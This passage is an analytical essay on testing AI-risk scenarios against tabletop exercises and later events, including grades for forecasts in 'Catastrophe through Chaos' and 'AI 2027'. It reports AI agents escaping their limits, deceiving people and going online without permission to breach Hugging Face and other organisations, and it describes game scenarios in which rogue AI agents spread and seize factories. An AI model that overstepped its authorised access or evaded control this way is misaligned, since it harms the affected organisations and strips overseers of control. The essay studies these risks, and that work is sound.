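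*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes one way this could happen, called the dangerous valley. Better alignment might make a system safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose deployment would bring 10 points of benefit to the company and 20 to society in total, while a catastrophe would do 50 points of harm to the company and 1,000 to society. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the company expects 15 points of harm and 10 of benefit, so it holds back. Safety work then cuts the risk to 10%. The company now expects only 5 points of harm, so it deploys, and society's expected result falls from 0 to −80 (20 − 100). Deployment would benefit society only if the risk fell below 2%.

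But this assumes the company would otherwise have held back. If it would have deployed at 30% anyway, society's expected result was already −280, and the same safety work improves it by 200 points. So the objection is weakest against helping the most reckless companies, such as the one in *Ten people on the inside*. It is stronger when a company sometimes stops. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, and a quick fix that got the model through those tests might have done more harm than good.

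Employees often can't tell which kind of company they work for, but they can still prefer work that greatly reduces the risk, or reveals it, over work that only makes a product more reliable. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* similarly recommends that public-interest institutions concentrate on alignment work aimed at large-scale risks. Governments can also narrow the range of risk at which a company would deploy but society would lose. If the law raised the company's cost of a catastrophe from 50 to 500 points, the company would deploy only when the risk was below 2%, which is also when society benefits. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so fines and lawsuits alone won't make its cost match society's for the worst disasters.

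A safety team can also give a company reputational cover, since the company may point to the team when critics call for regulation, even if managers ignore it. This is a good argument for some people to leave publicly, as several OpenAI employees have done. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although he thinks the decision depends on their skills. Those who stay could decide in advance what would make them resign, and tell a few colleagues. For example, they might resign if managers refuse for a second time to fix a known security hole. Without such a plan, they may gradually come to accept each new problem, as everyone else does.

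## Testing a nearcast against exercises and events

A ranking of safety work is no better than the invented scenarios behind it. One way to check a scenario is to have people play it out and see whether they behave as the writer expected. The other is to wait a year or two and compare it with what happened.

### Playing the scenario

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which people act out a crisis. An organiser gives each player a role, such as treasury secretary or head of an AI company, and describes the situation. The players argue about what to do and announce their decisions. The organiser works out the consequences, using judgement, written rules or dice, and describes the new situation. After a few rounds, everyone drops their role and discusses how it went. A nearcaster learns most when a player does something the written scenario assumed nobody would do.

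In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about AI, teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The people who run it have described what they saw in 43 games over four years. Races to build advanced AI destabilised the game world, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Good cybersecurity was crucial, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

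The finding about agreements is the most useful one for a writer. Hobbhahn assumes that countries fail to coordinate, but these games suggest a different failure, in which governments sign an agreement that then collapses. Preventing that would require work on inspections and penalties as well as on getting signatures.

However, these findings are the organisers' impressions of a game whose rules they also chose. If the rules make it easy to steal a model, security will look important in all 43 games. Repeating the game shows what its rules and players tend to produce, which may differ from what would happen in the world.

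### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game very close to a nearcast, set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's. Their research institute, RAND, ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

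In the first round, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This mildly supports the step in Barak's story where officials panic after an attack.

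Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players in all four games doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and much of the expertise they needed was inside AI companies. They also wanted a response plan and believed that nobody had written one. A commenter on *Catastrophe through Chaos* had tried to found an emergency response team for crises like this, which would have cost $200,000 to $500,000, but funders turned it down. The commenter thought about $1 million would be enough to create one now.

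The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how realistic RAND's game was. OpenAI publicly connected its own agents to the attack eight days after it ended, so the week that the game allowed for attribution was about right. However, in the game the government works out who was responsible, whereas in July the developer did. A government facing a similar attack might learn more by calling the leading AI companies than by analysing the code, provided that the companies have checked whether their own agents were involved.

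### Who was in the room

Of the 50 players in RAND's four games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One game consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. RAND's breakdown has no category for people from AI companies. The games are therefore reasonable evidence about what American officials would ask for in a crisis, but very weak evidence about how a company would behave.

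The US Army held an exercise with almost the opposite mix at the Pentagon in April 2026. Fourteen senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike joined Army leaders to discuss a severe cyber crisis set in 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that, after the exercise, the Army was considering giving AI agents more autonomy in wartime, when it might accept more risk than in peacetime.

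RAND's players asked for ways to switch machines off when faced with AI agents in a cyberattack, while the Army's players considered giving AI agents more freedom in response to one. The different scenarios explain part of this difference, but the players and the purpose also differed. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says the event was meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, and several of the companies sell such products. The result therefore deserves somewhat less weight, as would a safety organisation's finding that the world needs more safety organisations.

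The choice of premises can matter even more than the choice of players. A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises described opposite results. In the first, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's, everyone else behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage over the other players. Two games can't establish that American leadership is essential, but they show that a good outcome can depend heavily on one generous assumption.

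Games are best at exposing gaps. If a dozen experienced officials can't say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the gap is probably real, and one game is enough to find it. Games are much worse at showing how likely an outcome is. Something that happens in a third of all games will be missing from a set of four about 20% of the time (0.67⁴). Commercial pressure and the slow acceptance of warning signs also hardly appear, because nobody in a two-hour game loses an election, a job or a shareholding. Smith and colleagues themselves leave judgements about the best policies until they have many more runs.

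A nearcaster interested in companies could design a better test by giving several groups of managers the same worrying test result and release date for a model, but telling half the groups that their nearest rival was two months behind and the other half that it was ten months behind. If both halves released the model equally often, the lead would matter less than most nearcasts assume.

### How *Catastrophe through Chaos* has done so far

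Events are a harder test than games because nobody chooses the rules. Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*, published in early 2025, gives years only for its forecasts of AI capability. Its other claims describe the period before and around the arrival of transformative AI, which he expected in about 2027, so any verdict on them in late 2026 is provisional.

| Claim | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
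|---|---|---|
| In 2026, AI can reliably do machine-learning tasks that take a person eight hours | The best 50% horizon that METR had measured was at least 16 hours, but the 80% horizon was probably much shorter than eight | Right at 50%, probably wrong at 80% |
| It is extremely unlikely that any company will voluntarily pause | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, but neither stopped all development | Wrong about partial pauses, right so far about full ones |
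| The US passes no major law on the safety of frontier AI, and European rules are too weak to prevent a catastrophe | The main federal commitment was voluntary. Two states passed transparency laws, and European regulators gained the power to withdraw models | Right about Washington, undecided about Europe |
| AI systems misbehave regularly, and people keep using them | Agents from several developers escaped their limits or deceived people, and use kept growing | Right |
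| No misbehaviour is bad enough to justify drastic action | The attack on Hugging Face led to paused training, investigations and a lawsuit | Mostly wrong |

The first verdict depends on the meaning of "reliably". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two measures for each model. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that the model would complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it would complete four times in five. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR times people on a range of tasks, has each model attempt each task about eight times, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

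chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.58. If the same slope applied to Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that model would complete an eight-hour task about 60% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

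Most employers wouldn't call a 60% completion rate reliable. On the same slope, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 86 hours to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Later models may well be better than this estimate suggests. The measurements are also imprecise, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes after the tasks changed. Many of the tasks also involve general software work rather than machine learning.

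This ambiguity was there from the start. One reader of Hobbhahn's scenario replied in 2025 that AI still couldn't reliably do the 30-minute tasks that he said it had mastered in 2024. If a 50% success rate is enough, the reader was already wrong or soon would be, but at 80% the complaint was still roughly fair when METR tested Opus 4.5. Hobbhahn and the reader might have agreed about what the systems could do and disagreed only about what success rate to require.

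The verdict on misbehaviour matters more for a story about institutions. Another reader objected that Hobbhahn had assumed there would be no warning shot, meaning an accident frightening enough to change people's behaviour. The reader expected that if misaligned AI killed dozens of people in one incident, the public would react much as it did to Chernobyl, though the reaction might differ by country, as French and German attitudes to nuclear power do. Hobbhahn answered that even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI by then. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody but was enough to make companies hold back valuable work.

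So far, the reader is partly right, but the pauses were short or limited, and companies kept selling their existing systems. In a revised story, companies might stop for a few weeks after each incident, fix the immediate cause, and then resume the race. That is less bleak than the original because each stop is a recovery point.

We would learn little from counting correct verdicts. Several of Hobbhahn's claims were already true when he made them, including that the US had no major AI law, and it is fairly easy to predict that something will stay the same for two years. He also calls this his median scenario for catastrophe, not his median scenario overall. If companies pause more than he expected, we can't tell from the table whether he misjudged companies or the world moved off the path to catastrophe.

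### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many dated numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed path for how events will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on that path and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving along it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

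The third step produces a multiplier, where 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall figure for 2025 was about 0.65. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved the period again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

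| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by the middle of the year | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months between the top American companies |

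Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents also overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified (they expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%). They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The errors in *AI 2027* therefore look common rather than the result of a particular fixation.

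The 0.65 depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the project sensibly averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. With a multiplier of 0.84, the leap to superintelligence would begin in the spring of 2027, about 25 months after publication instead of 32. Writers can avoid suspicion of picking a convenient average by choosing the method when they publish the forecast.

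The project was also grading its own work, although it published the numbers, including an embarrassing one. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace the project's model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on its original graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

For anyone interested in institutions, the most important miss is the one about the lead, which the 0.65 doesn't include. The earlier calculation for Magma showed that a short lead can make a helpful delay harmful. A policy that depends on a nine-month lead could therefore fail even if every capability arrived on schedule.

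Claims about alignment are the hardest to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Verdicts on company behaviour can also go out of date quickly. Another reader thought *AI 2027* had exaggerated how long companies would keep their best models to themselves, because the delay seemed to be only about a month, but Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026.

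Other writers have also started to publish grades. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to judge. These scores are not directly comparable, because a forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only what is nearly certain.

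### A match three days early

Barak published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on 13 July 2026. In his hot mess story, one or two of the companies' internal models act in the outside world "without authority", and the public learns from this how powerful those models have become. Three days after publication, Hugging Face disclosed the breach that OpenAI's agents had caused.

This striking match proves little. OpenAI's agents had been getting online without permission since May, and Anthropic's models had breached real organisations from April, so Barak was describing something that had already begun, though hardly anyone knew. The match also covers only one of the story's seven steps. If each step independently had a 20% chance of coming true within a few months for reasons unrelated to the story, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%.

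The order of events was wrong as well. In the story, the government has already banned new models from general release after a terrorist attack, and the secrecy that follows makes the incidents alarming. In July there had been no such attack or ban.

Even a better match would leave the ending uncertain. Suppose someone gives the hot mess a 20% chance. They think an internal model has a 90% chance of acting without authorisation in 2026 if the hot mess is coming, and a 60% chance otherwise, since such accidents could easily occur in a world that turns out well. After the breach, they should raise the 20% to 27% (0.18 ÷ 0.66). An event that would be surprising in a world that turns out well, such as a panicked ban, would justify a much larger increase.

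### Objections to the method

One reader of Karnofsky's series complained that the word "nearcasting" gives the method credibility it hasn't earned. People trust now-casts of elections and weather because forecasters have checked thousands of them, while nearcasts have no such record. The reader suggested calling the method "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The complaint is fair, and the grading so far does little to answer it. By the usual formula, 69 independent forecasts give a hit rate to within about 12 percentage points either way, but five verdicts, as in the table for Hobbhahn, leave a margin of more than 40. A nearcast can still serve as a list of things that could go wrong without a track record, so the name does harm only when someone treats that list as a forecast.

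Another problem is that adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

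A nearcast gives a reason for each step, but the probabilities of the steps still multiply, as they did for Barak's chain of events. A story with five steps, each 70% likely, is only about 17% likely overall (0.7⁵).

This objection is a good reason to doubt the story's ending, but a weaker reason not to act on its early steps. The first two steps have a 49% chance of both happening, so a measure that becomes useful at the second step, such as a rule for stopping dangerous tests, will be needed almost three times as often as one that becomes useful only at the fifth. It may also help in other stories that share those two steps. When two measures are otherwise equally good, a nearcaster should prefer the one that works earlier.

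Readers also take single stories too seriously. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and many people read it as a prediction for that year. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. By February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Corrections like these reach fewer people than the story does. Publishing a second story with the same premises and a different ending would probably help more, because people who quote one would be more likely to know about the other. A funder or official can ask for both before paying for anything.

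The last objection is that a skilled defender can fit a story to any outcome. For example, a critic can say that 2026 refuted the claim that no company would pause, because two companies stopped training that they wanted to do. A defender can reply that a two-week stop isn't a pause. They can keep arguing because Hobbhahn didn't say how long a company has to stop, or how much of its work it has to stop, to count as pausing.

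Writers can prevent this by defining the claim and giving it a probability. Suppose Hobbhahn had given a 5% chance that any leading company would halt a major training run for at least two weeks by the end of 2026. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. OpenAI's August pause would probably have counted, for a penalty of (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90. A 30% forecast would have received a penalty of only 0.49. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* adds another protection by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

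If a company reads a warning and changes course, the warning will look like a failed prediction. This does happen, and nearcasters should hope for it. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim this afterwards, so nearcasters should say beforehand which actions would prevent the outcome. If nobody takes those actions and the outcome still doesn't occur, that counts against the scenario.

The Oxford philosophers and Washington officials who might use a nearcast seldom have time to grade one properly. They can still learn a good deal from a few questions:

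- Which of the story's conclusions did the writer put in as premises?
- Which claims have a date, a definition and a probability?
- Which of those claims would turn out false if nothing changed?
- What evidence would make the writer give up the story?
- Would the advice still be good if the last step never happened?
- Who has played or graded the scenario, and what did they stand to gain?
- Has anyone who favours the opposite policy written a story from the same premises?
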